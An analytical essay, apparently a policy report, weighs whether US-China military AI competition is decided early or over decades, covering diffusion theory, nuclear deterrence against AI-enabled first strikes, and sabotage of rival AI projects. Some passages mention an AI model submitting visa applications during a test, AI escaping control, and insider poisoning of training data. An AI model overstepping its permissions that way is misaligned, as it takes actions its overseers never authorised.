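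Clayton's argument is reasonable for some risks. A government whose own companies find a new kind of cyberattack first can warn its hospitals and power stations before an enemy uses it. Being first helps less if the danger is that a country's own AI escapes control, since the leader would meet that problem before anyone else had solved it. Clayton also does not say what counts as being first or when anyone will have secured that position.

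The task force's early work has mostly concerned oversight. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that at its first meeting the task force commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models, and discussed no new laws or rules. Its leaders also told AI companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test.

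In December the task force met companies that had signed a voluntary accord with Trump. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Neither deadline requires a military unit to field anything.

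Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has a role in both the task force and the January strategy. He will build the system through which AI companies report breaches and other problems. Hegseth's memorandum also makes Michael's office responsible for a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which can waive requirements that are not set by law. Michael therefore has to collect early warnings about AI while also removing obstacles to its use, and those jobs will sometimes conflict.

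### China's target years

China has published more distant targets than the United States, and writers often cite them as if they were dates for a showdown.

| Year | Where the target comes from | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | The Communist Party's Central Committee, October 2020 | Goals for the centenary of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces |
| 2030 | The State Council's AI development plan, July 2017 | Becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation |
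| 2035 | Xi Jinping's report to the 19th Party Congress, October 2017 | Basically completing the modernisation of defence and the armed forces |
| 2049 | The same report, which gives the middle of the century | Turning the PLA into a world-class military |

The 2027 target is about building up the PLA, and the year is the centenary of the PLA's founding. The Central Committee's communiqué gave no public test for meeting the target and did not order a war, although some American officials link the year to Taiwan. The last target, 2049, also falls on a centenary, that of the People's Republic.

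AI appears in these military plans mainly as "intelligentized" warfare. Chinese planners describe three kinds of modernisation. Mechanisation gives an army engines and armour, informatisation adds sensors, networks and precision weapons, and intelligentisation brings AI into command, planning and autonomous weapons so that a force can understand a battle and act sooner than its enemy. This aim is close to the American idea of a shorter kill chain.

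Chinese officials have described this transformation as unfinished. In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government said that intelligent warfare was on the horizon and admitted that the PLA had yet to complete mechanisation. At the 2022 Party Congress, Xi called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat forces. The policy is to mechanise the PLA, connect it through information networks and equip it with AI all at the same time, so some units may receive autonomous drones while others still wait for basic equipment.

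The 2030 target is the only one in the table specifically about AI, and it comes from a mostly civilian plan. The State Council wanted Chinese AI theory, technology and applications to reach a world-leading level, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan a year. The plan also includes defence uses, such as support for command decisions. But China could have a formidable military without meeting the industrial target, and meeting it would not necessarily mean that China could defeat the United States.

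American intelligence agencies also use 2030. In their annual threat assessment of 18 March 2026, they called China the most capable competitor in AI and judged that Beijing aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief. China's own plan is vaguer and does not mention displacing anyone. China had published its 2030 target nearly nine years earlier, so the American date should not count as an independent forecast. The agencies were also assessing China's aim, not predicting that China will achieve it.

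These targets are better evidence of what China's government wants than of what will happen. China chose its 2030 target more than five years before ChatGPT appeared, so the date can't reflect much knowledge of how today's AI would develop. Meeting the targets also wouldn't by itself win China the competition, because the outcome depends on its rival's progress too. If the PLA completed its modernisation in 2035 and the American military had improved just as much by then, the balance between them would be about the same.

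China's goals for 2035 and 2049 may count slightly against the view that the military competition will be decided early, because a government confident of settling it by 2030 would have less need for later goals. This evidence is also weak, since China adopted those goals in 2017 and may have just kept them.

### Whether speed can cost advantage

The main objection to rapid adoption is that an unreliable system can leave a force worse off than no system. Shinde writes that an autonomous weapon could fail because of bad data, misalignment or manipulation by an adversary. He warns that states racing for the first-mover advantage will neglect safety. The effect on morale could outlast the fault, since soldiers who see a drone attack their own side may refuse to use the next model, even if it works.

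Frequent updates also give errors more chances to spread. Suppose each update has a 5% chance of introducing a serious fault. With two updates a year, the chance of at least one is about 10%. With twelve, it is 46%. To bring the yearly risk from monthly updates below 10%, testers would have to cut the chance of a fault to less than 1% per update. A force that updates more often therefore needs better testing but has less time to test each update.

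Speed can also get a country into a war it did not want, and it is little use to a government that needs time to negotiate. Shinde describes a thought experiment by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, in which the American ships blockading Cuba during the 1962 missile crisis carry autonomous weapons that fire on any Soviet ship that crosses the blockade line. This might deter the Soviet Union, but only if its leaders believed the weapons were really autonomous. A technical failure could also start the shooting.

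Supporters of rapid adoption reply that slow testing is also dangerous. Some faults appear only when real units use a system, and an army that waits for the system to be perfect learns about them later. Hegseth wants operators to have AI, with feedback "within days not years", and accepts early failures as a way to learn. Trump's memorandum adds that America's competitors already use military AI with little regard for human oversight, so American caution would not keep the technology off the battlefield.

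They can also point to official requirements for reliability. Trump's June memorandum calls for military AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and gives officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods. The Air Force promises fallback systems and security checks that keep pace with new AI. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) cites the memorandum as one sign of a more cautious administration, but the Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift from cautious governance to prioritizing speed of adoption.

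Both readings have some basis in the memorandum, which orders faster adoption and more testing but doesn't specify which takes priority when they conflict. Hegseth had earlier been fairly clear that he wanted officials to approach such trade-offs "as if we were at war".

The reply is convincing for software that people use every day and can easily check. If an AI tool orders the wrong spare parts, a supply clerk will notice, and the next version can be better. It is much harder to improve weapons through use when they are meant for a war between the United States and China, because the two militaries are not fighting. Exercises and other wars can reveal some faults, but each side will keep its best countermeasures hidden until it needs them. A force could therefore complete dozens of rapid updates in peacetime without preparing its weapons for the countermeasures they would face in that war.

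## The view that the competition lasts decades and has no finish line

Jeffrey Ding disputes Anthropic's phrase "weeks, not years" and expects AI to change military power over decades. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, reviewed by Wellisz (2024) in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, draws on economic history to claim that countries rise much more by adopting broadly useful new technologies across many industries than by dominating a few leading ones.

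Ding calls these broad technologies general-purpose technologies. The usual examples are the steam engine, electricity and the computer. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and brings its full benefits only after other things change to suit it. Factories, for instance, needed new machine tools before each machine could have its own electric motor.

Ding and Dafoe (2023) apply the idea to armed forces in *Engines of power*. They argue that a general-purpose technology improves many military activities, whereas a narrower invention might produce one new weapon. It also makes the factories that supply the army more productive. Both effects come late, because units have to retrain people, reorganise and wait for related inventions.

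Inventing a technology first therefore matters little in this theory. Most of the development happens in civilian industry, and the militaries that gain most are those that can draw on it. For AI, Ding and Dafoe think a military needs many engineers who can adapt general models to particular jobs more than it needs star researchers.

### What electricity did for armies

People in the late nineteenth century expected electricity to produce war-winning weapons. In 1911 one magazine described a future in which, by 1950, invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores without warning. Armies and navies instead got searchlights, telephones, wireless telegraphy and electrical systems for aiming and firing guns. The aiming and firing systems helped make possible the dreadnought, the battleship that made earlier ones obsolete. Electric factories may have mattered even more, since their mass production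 gave the United States more than 250,000 aircraft in the Second World War.

The delays that Ding and Dafoe report vary a good deal:

| Technology | Starting point | Widespread or major use | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in American factories | Dynamo and light bulb, around 1880 | 1920s | 40 years |
| Radar | Hertz's work on radio waves, 1888 | 1940s | More than 50 years |
| Radio in the US Navy | First opportunity to adopt it, 1899 | 1914 | 15 years |
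| Submarines | First modern submarine, 1900 | Substantial fleets in all leading navies, 1913 | 13 years |

Ding and Dafoe include submarines as a contrast because they have few uses other than as weapons. But the US Navy took only about two years longer to integrate radio than the leading navies took to build submarine fleets. The long delays apply to electrical inventions as a whole, and militaries could adopt a single invention much sooner. Someone who thinks one use of AI could be decisive by itself should therefore expect a delay closer to 15 years than to 50.

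Their best evidence about who gains compares Britain with Russia. In 1904 Russia was the first country to jam an enemy's radio in battle, but it had few electrical engineers and relied on foreign suppliers for important parts. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had 25 telephones. The Germans could read detailed Russian marching orders and captured 100,000 men.

Russia's general backwardness might explain this, so Ding and Dafoe also look at submarines, which needed a much smaller pool of skills. Russia nearly kept up there. Its newest submarines matched the best foreign ones, and they sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic, while British submarines sank 15.

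Tannenberg also shows that a slow transformation can include sudden defeats. Ding and Dafoe date the full spread of military electricity to the Second World War, but Russia's disadvantage in telephones and codes had already helped to destroy one of its armies in 1914. The defeat did not decide the war, and Russia fought on for about three more years.

Ding and Dafoe count from AI's deep-learning breakthroughs in the early 2010s. If AI follows electricity's timetable, its full military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. That estimate depends on one historical case, as they acknowledge, and on the starting date. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would make the estimate about ten years later.

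A long competition can still have a winner. Ding and Dafoe argue that slow adoption can strengthen the countries already ahead, because those behind do not automatically catch up, and Ding's book is about how some nations overtook others. His theory therefore supports the claim that the competition will last decades better than it supports the claim that nobody can win. The theory's best reason for doubting a finish line is that the technology keeps improving and each use needs different skills and organisation, as when an army that had mastered searchlights still had to learn to use wireless.

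### Money and reorganisation

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official behind the Cuban blockade thought experiment, proposes that how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force must reorganise to adopt it. Reorganising is harder when it threatens what the force sees as its main job or the people at the top. He calls this adoption-capacity theory.

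The aircraft carrier is an example of an inventor failing at the second hurdle. Horowitz (2018) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that the British navy invented the carrier in 1918 but was so committed to battleships that it saw carriers mainly as a base for spotter planes. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and used carriers as floating airfields. The Soviet Union later tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed.

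Applied to AI, the theory predicts uneven progress. Training an advanced model takes expensive hardware, but running it needs much less of it, and a copy is just software. A remotely piloted Reaper drone and one flown by an algorithm could look identical from outside. Software that sorts drone footage, as the early Maven project did, doesn't threaten anyone's career, but replacing fighter pilots does. The US military declined to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on carriers by itself.

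Horowitz expects military AI to spread quickly and narrow the gap between the United States and China if it stays close to commercial AI. If it comes to depend on secret military research, or on computing power that few can afford, he expects the first to adopt it to keep more of an advantage. Ding and Dafoe disagree with him about the first case, because they think a military can have access to commercial technology long before it can use it well. An early American victory is hard to infer from either account, since China copies the technology quickly in Horowitz's and the United States needs decades to use it in Ding and Dafoe's. Horowitz limited his article to narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task, so his conclusions do not cover superintelligence.

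### How forces fight

In his book *Military Power* (2004), Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, makes the related argument that since the First World War, how armies use their forces has mattered more in battle than their technology. Skilled armies spread out, hide, combine infantry with tanks and artillery, and keep reserves well behind the front. These methods can let an army survive against better weapons, while armies that don't use them become easier to destroy as weapons improve.

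Biddle had earlier applied this reasoning to the 1991 Gulf War, which Aschenbrenner uses to show what a technological lead can do. Biddle argued that the coalition lost so few people because it used advanced weapons against an enemy that made serious mistakes. Iraqi units prepared their positions badly and often failed to post lookouts. Some American units with older equipment also took few losses. If Biddle is right, the same technological gap would have produced a much less lopsided result against a competent army.

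In the recent American air war against Iran, AI improved targeting without deciding the war. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites an official who said that computer vision raised Maven's capacity from under 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, but Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, finds that this has not brought strategic success.

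AI may eventually weaken Biddle's distinction between technology and skill. A system that planned operations well or trained junior officers could improve an army's skill as well as its equipment. The army would still have to trust the system's advice and practise acting on it.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known general case for gradual change in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They call AI "normal" because they think it should be understood like electricity or the internet, which changed the world profoundly but over decades.

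They divide the path from research to effect into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and then organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and better models do little to raise the limits on the later stages. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although this is widely known to be costly.

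Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment from diffusion, because giving people access to a tool doesn't make them use it well. In a guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they point out that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, puts the figure for paying users at under 7%.

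The same example also counts against them. When OpenAI released GPT-5, ChatGPT began choosing automatically when to use a thinking model, and the guide acknowledges that use of thinking models rose dramatically. Nobody had to retrain or reorganise. Some delays that seem to come from slow human habits are caused by product faults, which a company can fix quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor's approach also gives a reason to doubt that building AGI would end the competition. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil, they argue that nobody can know when a system is released whether it will transform anything, because that depends on what people then do with it.

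Military AI may be an exception. In *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, Sullivan (2026) notes that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say it has "unique dynamics". Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, argues that armies adopt AI faster than hospitals or banks do because fear of a rival encourages early use, taxpayers and civilians in war zones bear much of the harm when it fails, and secrecy keeps critics from seeing mistakes. In mid-2025, for example, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four competing AI companies, whereas a business would probably have chosen one.

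Sullivan makes a good case that armies will deploy AI early. He has less evidence that they will use it well, and secrecy could make that harder by hiding mistakes. When a lawyer cites a case that a chatbot invented, the judge notices and the lawyer learns from the mistake. But Sullivan notes that outsiders cannot establish how accurate Israel's AI targeting systems were in Gaza. If commanders cannot tell either, or would rather not know, they may be slow to improve a system even if they adopt it quickly.

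### Ding's reply to Anthropic

Ding used this history in May 2026 to criticize Anthropic's paper on 2028. He argues in ChinAI that the paper's first mistake is to assume that because transformative AI will arrive in two years, the decisions that settle the competition must also be made by then. He has heard since 2017 that AGI is about two years away. Even a correct arrival date would not show that the competition will be settled in those two years, because he thinks the effects on national power come much later.

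Ding also examines Anthropic's evidence for fielding in weeks, which comes from the war in Ukraine, where developers have cut the cycle of designing and testing weapons to weeks. He thinks people have exaggerated AI's part in the drones used there. Steckler's findings mostly support him, since every unmanned system in Ukraine still needs at least one human pilot. However, Steckler also cites a think-tank finding that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. One Ukrainian company's guidance modules cost $300 per drone, so a cheap addition to an existing weapon can evidently make a difference quite quickly.

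Ding rejects the idea that China would adopt AI faster if its models were as good as America's. He says Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, and China's military makes less efficient use of civilian technology. Cloud use is a measure of adoption, though an imperfect guide to military AI. If he is right, a long contest decided by adoption would probably favour the United States.

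Ding argues that chip controls may push China to develop its own advanced chips, and may lead other suppliers to reorganise so that future controls do not apply to them. If AI has a major effect only after ten years or more, these drawbacks matter more and the benefits shrink.

Suppose that controls keep China two years behind until 2033, by which time it can make all the chips it needs. If AI transforms military power in 2029, the United States will have its lead at that point and lose the use of the controls only later. If the transformation comes in 2037, the United States will already have lost both the lead and the use of the controls.

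The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the controls being an important cause of China's progress in chips. China wanted its own chip industry before the controls began and might build one anyway. Developers also need chips to run models as well as to train them, so a shortage could slow the wide adoption in China that Ding considers most important.

### Can AI escape the old timetable?

Software, unlike dynamos, costs almost nothing to copy. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute argues that the ideas behind AI cross borders so freely that the advantage goes to whoever can build on them and field them fastest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that new models reach users at once, but argue that users need time to change how they work and organisations need even longer.

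Easy copying also helps the side that is behind, so it doesn't explain why that side would stay behind for years. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that hostile states can match the most advanced capabilities within months.

Cyberattacks are the most serious exception. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can cause harm without slow organisational change. Paul Scharre, who studies military AI, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that he expects AI adoption to be fastest in cyberattacks. A small team can launch an attack, while the defender may have to persuade thousands of companies to install a patch. Forecasts that the competition will last decades are therefore little help in predicting when AI will make cyberattacks more dangerous. But such attacks would still have to disable a rival's forces to decide a military competition.

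Another objection is that AI might do the integration work itself, by connecting databases, rewriting old software and drafting new procedures. Ding answers with an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop", and their main job became designing the conditions in which AI agents worked. Since even three engineers had to change their jobs this much, he expects a whole military to take far longer to adapt. But AI also took over all the coding, which is a large part of the work, and later models may need less of the supervision that remained.

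The hardest objection is that AI might improve itself, which no earlier technology did. Derek Thompson, a journalist who admires Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, contrasts it with the belief that AI able to write its own code will start an intelligence explosion. Ding accepts that self-improving AI could speed up diffusion as well as research. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement would not remove obstacles outside the AI, such as laws, institutions and the need for real-world testing, but they admit that they are more likely to be wrong if it happens.

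In the history of electricity, radar took more than 50 years partly because engineers had to invent so much in between, and millions of AI researchers might shorten that kind of delay enormously. The US Navy's 15-year delay with radio came from senior officers who thought radio threatened their authority aboard ship, an objection that better technology would not have removed. Self-improving AI could therefore make the forecast of decades badly wrong if most of the delay in military AI comes from missing inventions, but the forecast is much safer if the delay comes from people protecting their positions.

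Steckler thinks a total war with a country like China would reduce most of the barriers to military AI, including this resistance, so a timetable based on peacetime may be too slow. But he warns that the change might come too late for that war. The Army took 12 years to replace its fitness test in peacetime, and the United States would need new doctrine and training, factories to build drones in huge numbers, and drone parts that it now gets from China.

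### What would count against the view

Narayanan and Kapoor make the testable predictions that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions are about how capable AI can become, so testing them would provide little evidence about how fast armies change. They do not specify in their guide what pace of military adoption would prove them wrong.

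One test, based on Ding and Dafoe's timetable, is whether by about 2032 most branches of a large military have reorganised their jobs, training and supply around AI and clearly outperform similar forces that have not. If so, AI would have done in 20 years what took electricity at least 40. A strong test of Horowitz's theory would be an air force replacing most of its piloted fighters with autonomous aircraft within five years, against the wishes of its pilots.

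Scharre says AI accounts for roughly 1% of the US defence budget, and a rise to 10% in a few years would also be hard to reconcile with gradual change. Counts of contracts, demonstrations or staff with chatbot access would be much weaker evidence of faster change, since all of them can grow while units keep fighting in the old way.

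## The view that rivals could block a decisive win

A country could build superintelligence first, field it quickly and still not win, if its rival could inflict too much damage in return or stop the attempt. The weaker side might retaliate with nuclear weapons, or sabotage the stronger side's AI project before it was complete. The two governments might also agree not to seek a decisive advantage.

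Retaliation gets the most attention because the means already exist. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, gives the example of North Korea, which has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by the research organisation RAND, Fearon argues that AGI, a term he uses to include superintelligence, would not change this.

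Fearon compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weak state can outbid a strong one if it cares more about the outcome, as it would if its survival were at stake.

Fearon accepts that better AI could still help a country take territory from a nuclear-armed opponent that would not risk destruction to keep it. He also thinks AI-enhanced targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. AI could therefore decide an important war while both countries kept their nuclear deterrents.

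A leader might also try to get its way without fighting, through economic pressure or cyberattacks. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, doubts this would work on matters a nuclear state really cares about. He told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output but little power to coerce it.

### What a disarming attack would have to achieve

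Strategists call a strike that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons a "splendid first strike". In a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined whether AI could make one possible. They went through the targets one by one in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

Submarines are generally the hardest to find. Radar works poorly through seawater, so navies mostly listen for them, and only low-frequency sound travels far. Nuclear-powered submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellite radar that might pick up a wake. Underwater drones could then follow any submarine it found. But a submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, so missing even one submarine could ruin the attack.

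From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Even so, it could not have carried out a disarming strike. Chinese submarines generally operate closer to home, where China can use its own sensors to protect them. A navy can also mislead searchers by playing recordings of a submarine underwater. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

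AI has a better chance against mobile launchers, the large trucks that carry Russian and Chinese nuclear missiles. The United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so developers have pictures to train AI on. In most unclassified models of such an attack, the attacker works out which areas the launchers are in and bombards those areas with nuclear warheads. AI could make the areas much smaller, so the attacker would need fewer warheads.

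The defender has cheap countermeasures that don't require AI as good as the attacker's. It can hang netting over roads, build decoy trucks or drive the real ones faster. In a crisis, it could also attack satellites and move its launchers through the resulting gaps in coverage.

An attacker could instead target command networks to stop the order to fire. Winter-Levy thinks cyber operations are the most plausible way AI could weaken deterrence, and also the hardest to assess. An intrusion might delay an order long enough for other forces to find the weapons. But Fearon expects disabling communications to have only a temporary effect, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

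Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister for the commander to open if he or she concludes that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if an attack killed its leaders.

Missile defences would have to stop any missiles that survived. Missiles fly between the United States and Russia or China in about half an hour, at 20 times the speed of sound. AI could help to predict their paths and tell warheads from decoys, but a rival can hide the data such a system needs to learn from, and decoys are often much cheaper than interceptors. One possible American system might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's, and Winter-Levy puts its cost at around $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

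States could also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can reportedly travel thousands of miles. Fearon suggests that a state worried about missile defence could hide small nuclear devices inside its enemy's territory, perhaps bringing them in along drug-smuggling routes. This would be an extremely dangerous way to restore deterrence, but it would be hard to rule out.

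### Why 99% is not enough

In a hypothetical case, a rival has 300 launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, three survive. The chance that none survives is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. For a 90% chance that none survives, the attacker would need about a 99.965% chance of destroying each launcher, which allows roughly one failure in 2,850 attempts.

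Missile defence is more useful after such a strike than against a full arsenal. A defence that stops 90% of warheads raises the chance that none gets through from 5% to 74% if each surviving launcher fires one warhead. The chance is 44% if each launcher fires three and the defence has to stop them separately. In either case, the attacker would still be taking at least a one-in-four risk of losing a city.

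The best objection to this arithmetic is that the launchers may not be independent. All 300 might use the same radio or software, so one flaw would expose them all.

Suppose the attacker has a 95% chance of disabling all the launchers through a shared flaw. If that fails, an ordinary attack has an 80% chance of destroying each one. Each launcher still has a 99% chance of being put out of action, and the average number of survivors is still three. But the chance that none survives is now 95%. In the other 5% of cases, about 60 launchers survive.

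The independent example therefore shows that a disarming attack needs either near-perfect weapons or a flaw shared by the defender's whole force, not that such an attack is impossible. States reduce the risk of a shared flaw by keeping different kinds of weapons, since a bug in a truck's radio doesn't reveal where a submarine is. The attacker would also need good reason to trust its 95% figure. Testing malware on the real network could look like the start of a war, and the accuracy of a simulation is limited by what the attacker knows about a highly secret system.

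Fearon doubts that any AI could reliably estimate the chance of success when thousands of uncertain steps must all work and nobody can rehearse them together. He cites RAND researcher Edward Geist, who makes the stronger claim that combining the necessary sensor data may be beyond any computer. Winter-Levy does not go quite that far.

Pimpale (2026) disagrees, arguing in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large AI lead could put deterrence at risk. He points out that a successful first strike could start and end a great-power war within hours. The defender would therefore have to complete the slow adaptation that sceptics rely on before the war began.

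Researchers disagree more fundamentally about how far anyone can reason about superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people who ask whether it could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon replies to this kind of argument that if AI can do anything physics allows, no defence is possible and discussing policy is pointless. He concedes that his case would fail if AI gave one side highly effective mind control. His countermeasures are a good answer to the methods people have proposed, but a method nobody has thought of could still defeat them.

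### What would take years to build

The methods differ greatly in how much construction they need. Once a better model worked, an intelligence agency could run it almost immediately on satellite images it already has. A new cyberattack might also be ready quickly, but only if the attacker had access to the target's networks or could soon get it.

The ocean sensors and missile shield that Aschenbrenner imagines would take much longer to build. Some of the sensors would have to be placed in waters the rival defends, and Winter-Levy says missile defences take years to develop. Even an attack on mobile launchers would need enough accurate weapons to strike every suspected location at almost the same time. If an AI designed all of this perfectly in 2028, its owner would still have to build the sensors, defences and weapons.

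The defender would also have to build some things. A new class of submarine can take a decade, as the American Columbia class shows. But netting and decoy trucks take much less time, and a state can begin using them before it knows exactly what the attacker has invented.

Winter-Levy says the deciding factor is whether AI creates new threats faster than states can respond to them. If it does, a deterrent could be vulnerable for a time. He and Lalwani take this possibility seriously in the case of an intelligence explosion, which Lalwani says could really change the calculation. Even then, Lalwani expects governments to need time to test the AI system, revise their plans and decide whether to trust it. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it was the only country with nuclear weapons.

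A government might also accept some risk of retaliation. American policy has long been to threaten an enemy's nuclear forces to limit the damage they could do. Supporters of this approach see a great difference between losing two cities and losing 20. Many academic theorists answer that even a small surviving force would be devastating enough to deter an attack. AI could therefore make an attack more tempting without making it safe. Whether the threat of retaliation still deterred an attack would depend partly on what losses a particular leader would accept.

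An earlier RAND paper focused on this human side of the problem. *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018) summarises its finding that AI might encourage people to take potentially apocalyptic risks. This finding is compatible with Fearon's argument that the ability to retaliate would survive, because a leader can overestimate an AI system that doesn't work and start a war.

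### Sabotaging the leader's project

A rival could act much earlier, by preventing the leader from completing a dangerous AI system. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to sabotage any state's aggressive attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction. Rivals would have a motive for sabotage whether or not the leader could control its AI, because the leader could use a controlled AI to dominate them, and an uncontrolled one would endanger them all.

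Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and his co-authors, both technology executives, describe a series of increasingly serious actions a rival could take. It would start by spying on the project's staff and their messages. It might then pressure an insider into tampering with the training data, or use hackers to make the finished model perform worse than its developers expected. Training runs are unpredictable enough that the developers might not realise anyone had interfered. The rival could go on to attack the data centre's cooling or power supply openly, then bomb the building. Beyond that, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

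The leader could try to protect its data centres by burying them. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, adding several years, and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The excavation would reveal the leader's plans to rivals, who could sabotage the site while workers were still digging. A government that began in 2027 would probably not have a protected, working centre by 2030.

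Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, accept that threats of sabotage could slow AI but doubt that the standoff would be stable. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development. They argue that the standoff would require security strong enough to keep models away from terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to observe and damage each other's projects. If developers came to need far fewer chips, rivals might also have trouble finding the projects. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in this scenario as high.

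Hendrycks and colleagues answer some of these worries in their original paper. They want governments to make clear in advance which acts would bring which responses, and to place data centres far from cities. A state that feared sabotage could let in inspectors to show that it was only running ordinary services. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest, while admitting that the idea is speculative, that the inspectors could be AI systems that examine the code and report whether it breaks the rules, without revealing any secrets.

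Deciding when to attack would still be difficult. A saboteur has to guess what a training run will produce, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an obvious event. Rendall and colleagues are unsure that cyberattacks would do enough damage. They also find it hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear-armed country over an activity that looks harmless. They cite a critique by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, and they urge states to develop better cyberattacks for sabotaging AI projects.

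Sabotage seems more likely to delay a project than to end it. Engineers can repair a cooling system and restart a damaged training run, so a rival would need repeated access. If the leader's AI became much better at cyber operations, the leader could block that access while still damaging the follower's project, as OpenBrain's side does in *AI 2027*. The threat of sabotage is therefore most convincing while the two sides are close, when neither has a decisive advantage anyway.

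### How a believed deadline could provoke an attack

Supporters of racing usually argue that superintelligence would be decisive and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and find only three situations in which a state could race without a serious risk of war. In one, its rivals don't realise what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing, and the state would have little reason to hurry. In another, the state keeps its project secret, but so large a project would involve energy use, supply chains and movements of researchers that rivals could monitor.

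In the third situation, the rivals think they have a good chance of winning the race themselves. They will think so only if the race is close, which leaves the leader no time to spare for safety. If the lead grows, they lose this reason to wait. A government that promises to lock in its advantage by 2028 therefore gives its rivals reason to think that 2027 may be their last chance to prevent it.

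Katzke and Futerman think the rival might choose a limited attack, by hacking or with conventional weapons, hoping that the war wouldn't escalate. They cite a war game about this kind of race, in which players who fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. War games are weak evidence of how real governments would act, since the players don't have to live with the results.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack on data centres might not destroy the programme, and China and the United States can each retaliate with nuclear weapons. But Rendall and colleagues also think a clearly visible intelligence explosion could lead leaders to take great risks, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Cuban missile crisis. Much of the world's supply of advanced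 chips comes from Taiwan, where a crisis could begin for other reasons.

Rendall and colleagues observe that states have fought preventive wars when they feared a rival was gaining a decisive advantage. But Hendrycks and colleagues recall a case where a state held back: the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. If the United States held back from attacking a country that did not yet have nuclear weapons, China or the United States might well hold back from attacking one that has hundreds.

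Karl Mueller, a political scientist writing in Kreps and colleagues, considers how a state could discourage such an attack, including one based on a false belief about AI. It could harden its data centres, threaten retaliation or offer its rival a reason to be patient, such as a share of the technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that war is especially plausible when the leading state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI for domination. Aschenbrenner's plan to promise China non-interference would depend on China believing the promise just when America became strong enough to break it.

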